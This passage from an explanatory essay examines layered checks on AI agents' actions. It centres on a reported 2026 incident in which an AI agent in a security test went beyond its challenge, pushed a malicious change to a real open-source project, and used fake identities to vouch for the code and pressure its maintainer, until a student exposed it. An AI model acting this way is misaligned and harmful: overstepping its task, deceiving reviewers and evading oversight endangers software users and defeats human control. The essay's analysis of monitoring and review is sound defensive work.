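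The engines' design was sound for normal flight. Four engines from different makers would have taken in the same ash and might well have stopped too, whereas a backup with different software could have saved Ariane 5. Bad input, such as the mistaken inventory in the earlier example, is an approval stack's equivalent of the ash. The engines worked again only after the plane had left the ash, and the stack's decisions would likewise improve only once someone corrected the inventory or gave a layer another source of information.

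### A malicious change that a person stopped

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, gave AI agents a cybersecurity challenge. AISI had deliberately given them internet access and switched off the developers' filters against misuse. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes how one agent went beyond the challenge and proposed a malicious change to a real open-source project. The agent also created fake identities to pressure the project's maintainer, who decides which changes to accept. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

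The warning came from a student who happened to notice the code, according to Carrier Management (2026). Two other accounts replied that nothing was wrong and gave detailed explanations. SC World's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026) reports that both accounts belonged to the agent. The student began to doubt the warning but then ran the code in an isolated environment and confirmed it was malicious.

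Two people favoured the change and one opposed it. Both favourable opinions relied on the agent's explanation, so they added no evidence beyond the agent's own word. The student's test was much stronger evidence because it did not depend on that explanation. The decision rule also mattered, since the maintainer could refuse the change however many accounts supported it.

Human review succeeded here, but this is weak evidence that a human layer will usually work. Nobody had assigned the student to check the code, and AISI says that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance, not on a technical barrier. The incident also can't show how much a person adds to a working AI judge, because no automated layer was reviewing the agent's actions before they ran. AISI discovered the activity only when its security team noticed unusual network traffic,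 and it has since begun adding monitoring that can block actions as they happen.

### Why successful checks are missing from the record

When any one check can block an action, every accident report will describe a case in which all the checks failed, however good the checks are. Suppose a company's agents propose 1,000 dangerous actions a year. An AI judge stops 900, and a human approver stops 90 of the remaining 100. That leaves ten accidents to investigate, and the approver failed in all of them. Someone who read only those ten reports might conclude that the approver was useless, but without the approver there would have been 100 accidents.

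The 90 successes may go almost entirely unrecorded. A nurse who notices a wrong dose corrects it and moves on, and a developer who refuses a command may ask the agent to try something else. Staff reports miss many failures too. After a cancer centre in Singapore stopped requiring double checks for medicines, reported errors fell from between six and eight a year to four. The observers in Sydney recorded about 70 errors per 100 doses, so a handful of reports a year is unlikely to cover everything that went wrong, and the fall in reports may not mean that the checks had been useless.

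Accidents also have several causes, and investigators must judge which ones mattered. In the Black Hawk case, the helicopters' electronic signals also failed to identify them as friendly. More careful wording between the pilots or a working signal might have prevented the shootdown. The case shows that two people can each rely on a check that the other has not made, but it does not show how often this happens.

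The AISI incident has the opposite bias. The public learned of it because a government institute investigated its own agent and published its findings. If a criminal had proposed the same change and the maintainer had refused it, the only record might have been a closed request on a website. Nobody knows how many similar changes other maintainers have accepted.

The Sydney researchers avoided much of this problem by recording every dose they watched, whether or not anything went wrong. A company can do something similar with a random sample of its agents' actions. Each layer would review every action in the sample, including any that another layer had blocked, without access to the other layers' decisions. A separate investigation would then establish which actions were dangerous. Because dangerous actions are rare, the company would have to plant some in the sample to measure how often the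 layers miss the same danger.
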